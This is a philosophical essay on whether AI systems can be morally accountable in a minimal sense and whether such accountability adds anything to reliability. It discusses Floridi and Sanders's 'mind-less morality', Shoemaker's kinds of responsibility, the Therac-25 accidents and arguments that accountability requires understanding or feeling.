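# Can AI Systems Be Morally Accountable in a Minimal Sense, and Would It Add Anything to Their Reliability?

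## What accountability, trustworthiness and reliability mean

To be morally accountable is to be a proper target of demands, censure or sanctions for what one has done. Philosophers have traditionally reserved moral accountability for human beings, and most tie it to understanding and control. Since the early 2000s, some have argued that artificial agents can be accountable in a minimal sense that requires no consciousness, free will or deserved blame. Opponents hold that accountability requires understanding or feeling. Others grant that a machine could meet the minimal conditions but argue that it would simply be a more reliable machine.

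In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients within two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up on accident reports among the causes. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. One operator testified that the machine gave many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety. She tended to ignore them and so failed to notice a setting that would overdose a patient.

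The hospital could sensibly switch off the Therac-25, and engineers could sensibly rewrite its software, but this would be no more a way of holding the machine to account than repairing a leaking boiler is. Nobody could usefully reproach the machine or expect it to make amends. A newer system that learns from its errors and produces a paragraph of reasons with every treatment plan looks closer to a human operator. How much closer depends on the kind of responsibility in question.

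### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1996 essay by Gary Watson, who distinguished attributability from accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it flows from her own values. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes such conduct as expressing who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Accountability exists where people demand certain conduct of one another and respond adversely when someone falls short. Because adverse treatment hurts, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives Watson's example of a man whose squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to develop respect for the standards others would apply to him. His conduct may still be attributable to him, but the case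 for blaming him is weaker.

David Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). In his view, a person is answerable for an action when others can ask for the reasons she took to justify it and assess her by them. She is accountable when she is open to sanction for flouting the demands that define a relationship. The sanction may be as mild as an expression of resentment.

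The case of the Therac-25 operator shows how these differ. Whether her habit of ignoring messages reveals carelessness is a question of attributability. Investigators could ask her why she ignored them, and she had a reason to offer. Whether the hospital could fairly discipline her is a separate question, and there the bad interface counts in her favour.

Little of this applies to the machine. It delivered the overdoses, but they did not reflect any values of its own. An engineer who asks why the beam was too strong will get an explanation, not a justification. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) illustrates the distinction with the question "Why are you so short?", which can at most be a request for an explanation, since it makes no sense to demand that anyone justify her height.

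In a reply to Shoemaker, Smith argues that there is only one kind of responsibility, answerability, rather than three. Shoemaker had imagined a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George misses Martha's hints every year and buys her carnations, her least favourite flowers, until she gives up in quiet disappointment. In another, she finds proof of his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker held that George was only answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith changes the carnation story so that Martha finally loses her temper. George and his conduct are the same in both versions, so her outburst cannot have changed the kind of responsibility he bears. On Smith's view, accountability is answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others.

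Smith's variation weakens the example more than the distinction, since one could still hold that a sanction has to pass a test of fairness that a mere question does not. (Smith would assign that test to the ethics of blame.) For machines, though, it matters more that neither Smith's position nor Shoemaker's allows accountability to have weaker conditions than answerability. Smith makes answerability the precondition of every moral response, and Shoemaker, as she reads him, sets stronger conditions for accountability than for answerability. Anyone who wants a minimal version of accountability for machines therefore has to base it on something else.

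### Four senses of minimal accountability

Those materials have come largely from outside moral philosophy, from fields known for using the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Writers on machines have used the word in at least four senses, and a system can be accountable in one sense but not in another.

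The thinnest sense of accountability is the censure sense, in which an agent is accountable if it is a source of good or harm that others may censure. Floridi and Sanders proposed it in 2004, comparing artificial agents with dogs, which people correct without holding them morally responsible. They consider a system a candidate if it can be described as interactive, autonomous and adaptive. The Therac-25 ran fixed software, so it presumably would not count as adaptive, but a treatment planner that keeps learning in use could.

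In the correction sense, a system is accountable if it can correct its conduct to fit moral norms. Suppose a hospital's triage model ranks patients by the expected cost of their care, and so puts poor patients at the back of the queue because hospitals have spent less on them in the past. Staff flag the error, engineers feed the flagged cases back into training, and the model stops making it. On a lenient reading, this is enough for accountability, and almost any machine-learning system with a feedback signal could qualify if someone has built the norm into that signal. A stricter reading requires norm-responsiveness, which means adjusting conduct to a norm because it applies, including in new cases. The model would also have to stop disadvantaging, for example, deaf patients who have thinner records because they telephone the clinic less often, even though nobody had flagged them. Even if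 it did, it might only have generalised well from its examples rather than responded to the norm.

The account-giving sense comes from political science. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes Mark Bovens's definition, which most of this literature uses, of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all the parts of this definition in the Magna Carta of 1215. The barons elected twenty-five from among themselves as the forum, any four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter with all their might.

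Most work on AI treats the developer or the operator as the party who must give an account. Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need to fill that role. They adopt a division of accountability into three phases: information, debate, and judgment or sanction. The agent would have to decide beforehand what records to keep, and choose its actions knowing that someone may ask it to explain them. An agent that runs on a large language model can already write a report and answer questions about it, so it can outwardly complete the first two phases, though the report may not describe what actually produced the conduct. Sanctions are harder. Cranefield and Oren have in mind a rational agent that devotes more resources to the goals for which it is accountable in order to avoid penalties, and a penalty can work on such an agent only if it enters into the agent's objectives.

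Kun regards sanctions as indispensable and complains that people too often cannot question today's AI, discuss matters with it or sanction it. The complaint about questioning fits a credit-scoring model better than a chatbot, which will respond to almost anything, but the complaint about sanctions fits both. Kun proposes that the forum question a responsible party about the AI. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and denies that a system could be a party to the exchange. It draws on Robert Brandom's account of conversation as scorekeeping, in which speakers track what each of them is committed and entitled to. People assess a language model's outputs as part of that practice, but the model keeps no score itself.

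That leaves the designation sense, in which the accountable party is whichever one a community chooses to burden with obligations and sanctions. Joanna Bryson similarly defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022) notes that a community may designate people who did not directly cause a harm, because they are wealthy or can explain what happened. So any system that people can single out, even the Therac-25, could in principle be accountable in this sense.

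In practice, a sanction has to take something away, so a plausible candidate for accountability would have a lasting identity and perhaps funds or a licence to operate. Lawyers look for such a party behind the AI system. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability for software agents as a reliable path, subject to due process, from the agent's action to a definite legal principal. Someone who can observe everything an anonymous agent does may still have no one to take to court. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) considers a definition like Bryson's and concludes that, if the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve a society, only humans should count as moral agents.

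### Reliability, and what trust adds to it

Reliability has a clearer definition. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held in 1976 that a way of forming beliefs is reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also produce them in relevant situations that might have arisen. If we replace true belief with success at a task, the condition applies to both people and machines. A radiation machine that had given every patient so far the right dose would still be unreliable if an ordinary sequence of keystrokes, which no operator had yet typed, would have produced an overdose. Engineers call much the same idea robustness, which Cooper and colleagues describe as whether a model behaves as expected under likely, unlikely, anomalous or adversarial conditions.

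Goldman's condition leaves open which unrealised situations are relevant, and nobody can observe them. Reliability therefore differs from measured reliability, which is the part of it that tests and records have established. Measured reliability always has a margin of error. Suppose a machine gives a thousand treatments without a fault. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5 per cent only once p exceeds about 0.003. At the usual level of confidence, the clean record therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about three in a thousand. This bound applies only to treatments drawn from the same range as those in the test.

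A reliable thing need not be trustworthy. People are disappointed when a lamp they rely on fails, but they feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret they trusted her with. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the field, Durán and Pozzi (2025) therefore analyse trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Trustworthiness is likewise reliability plus something else, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Annette Baier says it is goodwill towards the person who trusts. For Russell Hardin, a trustworthy person has reasons of her own to count the other's interests among hers. Karen Jones requires that the trusted person be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Katherine Hawley requires no special motive, only that a trustworthy person take care to meet her commitments.

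Durán and Pozzi also mention that the extra factor is often a form of responsibility, so accountability might be that factor. A machine that is incapable of goodwill may still be capable of accountability in the minimal sense, which could then serve as X. But if minimal accountability is only reliability under another name, the formula counts reliability twice and still lacks an extra factor.

### The property and the attribution

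Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but their trust did not make her competent.

Accountability, likewise, can be a property of a system or something people attribute to it. Giving a system the capacity to detect and correct its errors may change its conduct, whether or not anyone calls it accountable. If users start to call an unaltered system accountable, their own beliefs and behaviour change but the system does not, just as Martha's outburst changed nothing about George. People may well attribute accountability to AI systems that do not yet have it. According to *Follow the Norm* (2026), AI systems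 are not persons with moral standing, yet their increasingly humanlike presentation encourages users to treat them as accountable persons.

Some philosophers would resist such a sharp distinction. P. F. Strawson explained responsibility through resentment, gratitude and other attitudes people take towards one another's good or ill will. On Watson's reading of him, people are responsible because others hold them responsible, and there is no independent fact about whether they are. Shoemaker (2017) discusses an objection, which he quotes from Fischer and Ravizza, that such a theory blurs the difference between being responsible and being held responsible. According to this objection, a society that never held women responsible would be mistaken, and so would one that held people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible.

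The objection is strongest where accountability depends on capacities. In the designation sense, attributing accountability does create the status, much as a vote makes someone mayor without making them better at the job. Attribution can still affect a system indirectly. A developer who fears public censure may retrain the model, and an agent of the kind that Cranefield and Oren envisage would adjust its plans because it expected a hearing. The change then comes from the developer or from a capacity the agent already had.

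If minimal accountability adds anything to reliability, it could do so through the system's conduct, the user's knowledge, or the behaviour of people and institutions. To test for an effect on conduct, one can count the wrong doses from a treatment planner that corrects itself and states its reasons, and compare them with those from a planner that does neither. The user wants calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Knowing that a system is accountable helps her with this only if she can infer something from it that test results and error rates do not already show.

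The effect among people and institutions could also be bad. Cooper and colleagues revisit Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that people use computers as scapegoats, blaming a machine as if it were a moral actor and obscuring the people who ought to answer for what happened. A hospital that blamed the Therac-25 itself would have had less reason to ask the manufacturer how it had tested the software.

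## The view that accountability needs no mind

The censure sense of accountability comes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. They claim that an agent can do good or evil, and be accountable for it, whether or not it has a mind. They call this position "mind-less morality".

### Levels of abstraction

The argument starts from the observation that people can describe the same thing by attending to different features. Suppose we overhear three people talking about something we cannot see. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine is not the original one. Carole, an economist, says spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car or a motorcycle, though it could be an aeroplane. Floridi and Sanders call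 the set of features each person attends to a level of abstraction. More exactly, an observable is a variable with a defined range of values and a statement of which feature it represents, and a level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

They hold that "agent" has no definition that works at every level, so anyone who calls something an agent must also say at which level. They still think some descriptions are better than others, since people can rank levels, for example by how informative they are or how well they fit the data.

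In very abstract terms, an agent is anything that affects its surroundings, including an earthquake. To exclude earthquakes, Floridi and Sanders add three conditions. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus, and adaptive if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A hospital thermostat that reads the temperature and the patients' data and controls a heater is interactive, but it is neither autonomous nor adaptive. A more advanced thermostat that could also change state by itself and revise its criteria for heating the ward would be an agent.

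Of the three conditions, adaptability depends most on the level of description. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box holds beads whose colours stand for legal moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays that move. After the game, for each box he used, he removes the drawn bead if Menace lost, adds another of the same colour if the game was tied, or adds three if Menace won.

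Suppose the box for the empty board holds four beads for each of the three possible openings: corner, edge and centre. Menace opens at an edge and loses. The box now has three edge beads out of eleven, so the chance of an edge opening has fallen from 33 to 27 per cent. In the next game, Menace opens in a corner and wins. The box then has seven corner beads out of fourteen, which raises the chance of a corner opening to 50 per cent. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

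Someone who watches a single game sees a system that is interactive and autonomous but cannot tell that it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the openings shift towards the corners and infers that the rule for choosing moves has changed. At that level, Menace is adaptive and therefore an agent. A third observer opens the boxes and reads the operator's instructions. At her level, the rule has always been to draw a bead from the right box and adjust the boxes after the game. Only the number of beads has changed, and that is part of the machine's state, so Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

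Floridi and Sanders take Menace to represent machine learning in general, and the same is true of modern neural networks: a user sees a system that changes its behavior when corrected, while an engineer sees a fixed procedure that updates a large array of numbers. Floridi and Sanders think the user's level is appropriate for most commercial software, since its users cannot read the code. In their view, the accountability of artificial agents became a critical issue only when people began to download programs whose workings they could not see.

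### H and W

They count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil. This criterion leaves open whether people should judge the action by its outcome or by the intention behind it.

In their test case, a hospital security camera records two entities, H and W, looking after patients. Both record information about the patients' health, make flexible decisions based on past and new information, such as changing the room temperature, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have succeeded or failed. Then H kills a patient and W cures another. Since both are interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and one has caused evil and the other good, both are moral agents. One is a human being and the other a machine, but the recording doesn't show which is which. Anyone who wants to deny that the machine is a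 moral agent has to name something the camera missed and explain why it matters.

The camera doesn't record much of what the hospital would want to know. If H is a nurse, the police will ask whether she meant to kill the patient. If H is a machine, an engineer will go through its logs and check every other copy for the same fault. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because they treat intention as relevant to a later question about responsibility. The case shows that one description can fit both a human being and a machine, but they chose the description to fit both.

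Whether a moral agent is good or bad depends on a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a given level and returns a single value. The agent is good if that value does not exceed an agreed tolerance. For the advanced thermostat, the function measures the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, it could be the percentage of messages that the filter misplaces. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a filter that handled 5,000 messages would be morally good if it misplaced no more than 50. People use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. Floridi and Sanders think that people can usually only partly quantify the threshold for a human agent. The filter's threshold is just a maximum error rate, so calling the filter "morally good" is already very close to calling it "reliable".

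### Goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility

Critics may object that a machine has no goals. Floridi and Sanders reply that software often shows goal-directed behaviour, so one could add goals to the conditions and both H and W would still pass. They prefer to leave goals out because a more general analysis makes it easier to understand the good and evil that groups and organisations cause.

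They also answer the objection that a machine does not mean to do anything. They say the objection presupposes access to an agent's inner states, which nobody can guarantee in practice, even for human beings. Whether H meant to kill the patient bears on whether H is to blame, but H was the source of the killing either way. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would count human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies without feelings or intentions.

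Their reply on freedom is weaker. They argue that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. Menace is non-deterministic because the operator draws its beads at random, but a roulette wheel is non-deterministic too. The claim that a machine could have chosen differently presupposes that it chooses, which the objector doubts. The reply works only if moral agency requires so little freedom that a system has enough whenever an observer can say it might have done something else.

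Floridi and Sanders think that only the objection from responsibility has real force, and they concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. But they deny that a moral agent must be open to praise or blame. Those who assume otherwise, they say, commit a "juridical fallacy" by reducing all talk of how agents ought to behave to talk of who is responsible. On their definition, an agent is accountable for a morally qualifiable action if it is the source of that action. To be responsible, it must also have had the right intentional states. This is a thinner sense of accountability than being a proper target of demands, censure or sanctions. A machine is accountable in that fuller sense only if censure is a fitting response to it.

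They offer three examples of accountability without responsibility. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although it treats the search only as a game. Oedipus is not responsible for killing his father and marrying his mother, because he did what he could to avoid both, yet he remains the source of the evil.

These examples do show that people identify sources of good and evil without blaming them. It is less certain that they help the case for machines. Parents correct a small child partly because she will grow into someone who can be responsible. The dog enjoys its reward. Oedipus blinds himself because he understands what he has done, and without that understanding his story would be a string of accidents. In each case, something besides being a source of good or evil makes the response fitting, and a program may not have it.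 (Those who hold that accountability requires consciousness would say that this is what the program lacks.)

### When the code is visible

If agency depends on the level of description, so does accountability. Awkwardly, a manufacturer could then make its treatment planner accountable by keeping the code secret, and an inspector who obtained the code could make it unaccountable by reading it, even though neither had changed the planner.

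*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, takes the designer's perspective on hypothetical agents that run on tables of instructions, some of which the agents can modify and some of which they cannot. An agent with an unmodifiable table may look like a moral agent to its user, but the designer can see that it is not one and bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

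Floridi could reply that the inspector has only moved to another level, and that at the user's level the planner is as much an agent as before. He could add that the same is true of humans. If neuroscientists described a nurse as a system that moves from state to state by fixed rules, she would not be adaptive at their level either, but nobody would conclude that she was no longer accountable. This seems right about adaptability. However, the nurse would still understand a reproach, no matter how much the neuroscientists knew about her brain, and this is a reason to hold her accountable that does not depend on the level. Floridi and Sanders cannot appeal to it, because they have set understanding aside.

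They could more plausibly defend the user's level by its purpose. An engineer who wants to alter the planner needs to see the code, but a hospital that can only accept or reject the planner's advice has little use for it. Even the engineers who build large neural networks learn much of what they know about them by observing their behaviour, since they can learn very little from a list of billions of numbers. The user's level is therefore often the right one, but it is right because of what the user can see and do. The argument gives the user a reason to treat the planner as something that learns, and perhaps to tell it when it is wrong, but does not show that the planner has any property that a complete list of its inputs, outputs and updates would leave out.

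### Censure and repair

People censure one another in ways that range from mild social disapproval through isolation to capital punishment. Floridi and Sanders propose three counterparts for artificial agents, in order of severity: monitoring and modifying them, which they equate with maintenance, moving them to a disconnected part of the network, and deleting them without backup. They point out that antivirus programs already do much the same when they repair, quarantine or delete a file.

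The comparison with antivirus programs weakens their case, because an antivirus program gives the same treatment to an infected document, which is hardly an agent. They also say that re-engineering a harmful program is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. If the right response is the same for an agent as for a document or a river, it makes no practical difference whether something is an agent.

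Still, we can distinguish censure from repair. A technician repairs a machine by restoring it to its specification. The triage model that put poor patients at the back of the queue had met its specification, which was to predict the cost of their care, and it did harm by meeting it. To correct it, the staff had to apply a moral standard that the specification did not contain. We could reserve the word "censure" for such corrections. The difference would then lie in the standard people apply, not in anything the machine receives, so a town could also censure a badly placed road.

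A more promising form of censure appears in Floridi and Sanders's discussion of professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, has a code of ethics with sixteen guidelines. Floridi and Sanders find that almost all of them make sense for artificial agents. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding, which they think may be too much to expect of a human software engineer as well. The code also treats violations as inconsistent with membership, which presupposes a membership list from which the association could remove an unethical agent.

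A doctor removed from the medical register loses her livelihood and knows why, while a program removed from a similar register would lose nothing that matters to it. But removing the program would still warn other hospitals and give its developer a reason to act, which fixing it without public notice would not do.

### Intention and appearance

*Computer systems* (2006), by the philosopher Deborah Johnson, finds that the behaviour of computers meets four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency but fails the other because computers have no mental states. Johnson argues that even if someone could describe them as having mental states, they would not have "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

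She distinguishes computers from rocks and rivers because a computer system is made for a purpose and carries the intentions of its designers and users. It therefore belongs to the moral world as an entity but not as an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her view, attributing independent agency to a computer disconnects it from the people who create, deploy and use it, and so limits the possibility of intervening. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, likewise refuse to separate computer systems from their designers and the social conditions of their use. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, add that companies may have a commercial incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the companies to the models.

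The two sides disagree less about intention than they seem to. Floridi and Sanders accept that responsibility requires the right intentional states, but they use "moral agent" in a sense that doesn't require them. They could also ask Johnson at what level she observes freedom in human beings. In reply to her practical worry, they can say that accountability is not a fixed quantity, so a hospital can add the planner to the list of sources of harm without removing the developer. They also hold that people who create artificial agents have a special responsibility for them.

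However, the benefits they claim for their view suggest otherwise. They argue that if we recognise artificial agents as accountable, we will be less likely to "assign responsibility at any cost", and we can stop the regress of looking for a responsible individual whenever something evil happens. They describe the difficulty of always finding an accountable human as insurmountable. Teams write software, often with ready-made components of uncertain origin, and some programs are the output of other programs. This makes it harder to find the people who contributed to a harm, but it does not mean there are none. Leveson and Turner faced some of these difficulties with the Therac-25 and still found several human failings behind the accidents.

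Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, agrees with Floridi and Sanders that the search for mental states is hopeless but thinks they have replaced it with something similar. They no longer need to know what is going on in an agent's mind, but they claim to know what is going on in a system. He objects that the vocabulary of systems is a human product, so using it does not free Floridi and Sanders from a human point of view. He also objects that they separate agency from responsibility, whereas people who perceive moral agency in someone ordinarily hold that person responsible.

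Coeckelbergh would go by appearances instead. A theatre audience judges an actor's grief without asking whether he really feels it, and Coeckelbergh thinks courts and neighbours also have only appearances to rely on when they judge people. If a robot appeared to be free, rational and conscious, people would be justified in holding it "virtually" responsible. They could respond with virtual blame, which requires only that the robot appear to suffer. When he wrote, he thought that no robot met this condition, and that people should blame users and designers until one did. Some users of today's chatbots may feel that it has been met.

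The trouble with this proposal is that appearances are easy to produce. Suppose a company sells two versions of the same treatment planner, one of which has a warm voice and apologises for its mistakes. Only the apologetic version might be virtually responsible, although both recommend the same wrong doses. Coeckelbergh himself thinks virtual punishment would not help protect people from harm and might make society less humane.

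Floridi has since developed the claim about agency. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, his 2023 paper on large language models, reports that one model gave a foolish answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. But he argues that these models do more than parrot their training data, since they combine it into new texts. A 2025 article with the same main title argues more generally that agency can take many forms and that AI is one that requires no intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a lecture at the Moritz College of Law, he describes AI systems as shaping outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

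This is the 2004 view of agency with much better examples, but it gives no further reason to think that AI can be accountable. Someone who believes that accountability requires understanding can agree that AI acts without understanding and conclude that it is not accountable. Wong (2025) doubts even that artificial systems can act, and names Floridi among the writers who simply assume it. That is a little unfair, since the 2004 paper states conditions for agency. But they are so easy to meet that they will not persuade anyone who thinks that acting involves more.

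### Accounts that start from practice

Other philosophers start from the practice of holding someone responsible and ask what the target must be like for the practice to make sense. John Sullins partly takes this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires a robot to be free of direct control by others, to behave in a way that looks intentional at a suitable level of abstraction, and to occupy a position of responsibility. His example is a robot that carries out all the duties of a human nurse and understands its role in the health-care system. A machine that merely happened to cause good or evil would not qualify.

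Daniel Tigard, in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), argues that contemporary theories of responsibility already leave room for machines, so we need not devise an artificial conception of agency first. If there are several kinds of responsibility, as Shoemaker believes, people could hold a machine responsible in some ways but not in others. A hospital could demand reasons from a diagnostic system, or restrict its use after an error, without supposing that the error revealed the system's character. The machine must be able to do what each response calls for. To be answerable, it has to produce its reasons, and to be accountable, it has to change when sanctioned. But although sanctions are among the easiest responses to direct at a machine, they belong to accountability, for which Shoemaker sets stricter conditions than for answerability.

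Forward-looking accounts justify blame by its effects. Manuel Vargas argues in *Building Better Beings* (2013) that praise and blame are worth having because, over time, they make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Victoria McGeer compares blame to scaffolding. In her view, people remain sensitive to moral reasons partly because others expect it of them and complain when they fall short, and those who complain treat the offender as someone who can do better.

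On these accounts, a machine would be a suitable target if blame made it more sensitive to moral considerations. Menace improves when it loses beads, but it does not get better at recognising anything moral. A language model is a harder case. If a user calls its answer callous, it will often give a kinder one, and training later versions on such complaints may make them less callous too. But the model may have learned to avoid callousness or only to avoid displeasing its users, and we could tell the difference only where a callous answer would please them.

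Forward-looking accounts face the objection that they would justify blaming innocent people whenever it did some good. Vargas can reply that the effects of blame justify the practice as a whole, while the rules of the practice determine who is blameworthy in a particular case. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not show that its planner was blameworthy merely by showing that it made fewer errors after staff reproached it. The hospital would need to show that a general practice of blaming such planners worked better than a practice of blaming the developers and retraining the planners. I expect the latter practice would work better in most cases where someone can retrain the planners.

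*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of obligations, meaning rights and responsibilities, that societies confer to solve practical problems. This view does not require the machine to improve. A society can confer only the parts of the bundle it needs. It could allow an AI agent to make contracts, and create an identifiable individual for others to sanction, without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

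This is accountability in the designation sense. It requires little of a machine's psychology, but it has demanding administrative conditions: others must be able to find the agent again, distinguish it from its copies and take something away from it. Ships meet these conditions. Under admiralty law a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. The ship doesn't have to care about being seized, because seizure works by costing the owner money. Software meets the conditions less easily, because an operator can delete a sanctioned agent and start an identical one under another name, unless the law requires registration or a deposit. Bryson sees no coherent reason to create machines that compete with human beings for moral agency.

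Cranefield and Oren require more of a machine than Leibo and colleagues do, and they use a fictional earthquake to illustrate what it would have to do. A human operator supervises robots and drones sent by several countries. A supply robot, S1, takes a longer route to give way to a robot that is rescuing casualties, and runs into an uncharted obstacle. The supplies are hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The operator asks S1 why it did not request a special mapping flight. S1 replies that its norm allows such requests only if the mission has a priority above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The mission had a high enough priority, but the map was only two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour for all the robots and sends a large drone with the supplies.

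The operator also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance checks, and a few days later several of them stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician, so a new norm requires operators to do so. The inquiry reaches the person who gave the order, rather than stopping at the machines as Johnson fears it might.

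To take part in such an inquiry, S1 must record what it knew, which options it considered and why it chose as it did. It must also select what is relevant for a person who could not read the whole record, and it must answer follow-up questions and adopt new norms. An agent that holds others to account needs further abilities, such as judging whether an inquiry is worth the effort. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes for a trip to the airport, a passenger has grounds for complaint after 31 minutes, but complaining may not be worth the trouble unless she has missed an expensive flight. Cranefield and Oren present most of these abilities as research problems, and they warn that remedies can build up into bureaucracy, as they do in universities.

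Nobody in the example censures S1, which followed its norm correctly. The improvement comes from its answer, which exposed a bad rule. An engineer could have found the same rule in the code, but an operator with robots from many countries may have neither the code nor the time to read it. People who depend on machines they cannot inspect or retrain may have no better way to correct them than asking questions. This partly supports Floridi and Sanders's idea that accountability matters most when people cannot see the code, although the support comes from the value of giving accounts, not from censure. Asking questions also works only if the answers are true. S1 applies explicit norms and can report which one it used, but a language model may be unable to do so.

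## The view that accountability requires understanding or feeling

In Cranefield and Oren's earthquake story, the operator learned something useful by questioning S1, although nothing suggests that S1 understood the suffering of the wounded or regretted the delay. Many philosophers would say that S1 was therefore not morally accountable. Some think censure makes no sense unless its target can feel it, and others think a machine without feelings cannot understand what is wrong with hurting people. A separate argument, which would apply even to a machine with feelings, is that a machine cannot be responsible for acting on values its designers gave it.

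The arguments about feeling deal with phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. Sentience is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A system could store information, reason with it and act on it without either.

### Pride and shame

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, treats accountability as part of what "moral agency" means, since anything subject to moral standards has to answer for its behaviour under them. He reports general agreement that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. A man does not choose freely if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. To know right from wrong, an agent needs moral concepts and a grasp of basic principles, and it must be able to see which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle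 to clear cases. Neither condition mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks that both presuppose it. His argument about accountability runs as follows:

1. An agent is accountable only if it can be rational to praise, reward, censure or punish it.
2. These responses are rational only towards beings that can experience conscious states such as pride and shame.
3. A machine without consciousness cannot experience such states.
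4. Therefore, a machine without consciousness is not accountable.

The claim about pride and shame is true of one familiar kind of censure. A senior nurse who rebukes a junior one for leaving a patient unattended wants him to feel ashamed, and it would be silly to rebuke a treatment planner with that aim. But public censure also warns other people, so a medical council would have reason to criticise a surgeon publicly even if he would feel no shame. Himma could answer that the surgeon is still the kind of being that can feel shame. That preserves the premise, but the surgeon's capacity for shame is irrelevant to the council's reasons, which all concern other people.

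He has a better answer. If a council published the same criticism of a planner, patients and hospitals would learn what they needed to know, but they would learn that from a product recall too. A council that censures someone also tells her that she ought to have acted differently. Without a recipient who can take this in, the criticism is only a warning.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, separates the question of whether an agent deserves praise from the question of whether praising it serves a purpose. If people praise an agent to make it happy, the praise serves no purpose when the agent feels nothing. But the agent may still deserve the praise if it did the right thing for the right reason. People already judge the dead this way. Historians blame generals who can no longer feel anything, although those generals could feel when they gave their orders.

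In his thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen discusses an "Epistemic Challenge" to the view that moral agency requires consciousness. According to this challenge, people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing whether anyone else is conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. Critics reply that we do know that other people are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are hard to verify. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the challenge to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. Even this version seems inconclusive, because people might identify moral agents by signs that usually go with consciousness, just as they could identify water long before they knew its chemical composition. They could then be misled by a machine that showed the same signs without being conscious.

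### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Robert Sparrow made a related point about punishment in 2007. According to Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, he argued that it is difficult to hold robots responsible because they cannot suffer. On his account, holding someone responsible requires at least that we can conceive of rewarding and punishing them. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, similarly argues that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since the loss of freedom punishes only a being that values freedom.

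This seems right about punishment, which is meant to make the offender worse off. But it may still be possible to sanction a machine. Cranefield and Oren's rational agent would try to avoid a penalty whether or not it minded being penalised. Like a parking charge, such a penalty can deter without condemning. Kun, who insists on sanctions, could accept penalties of this kind.

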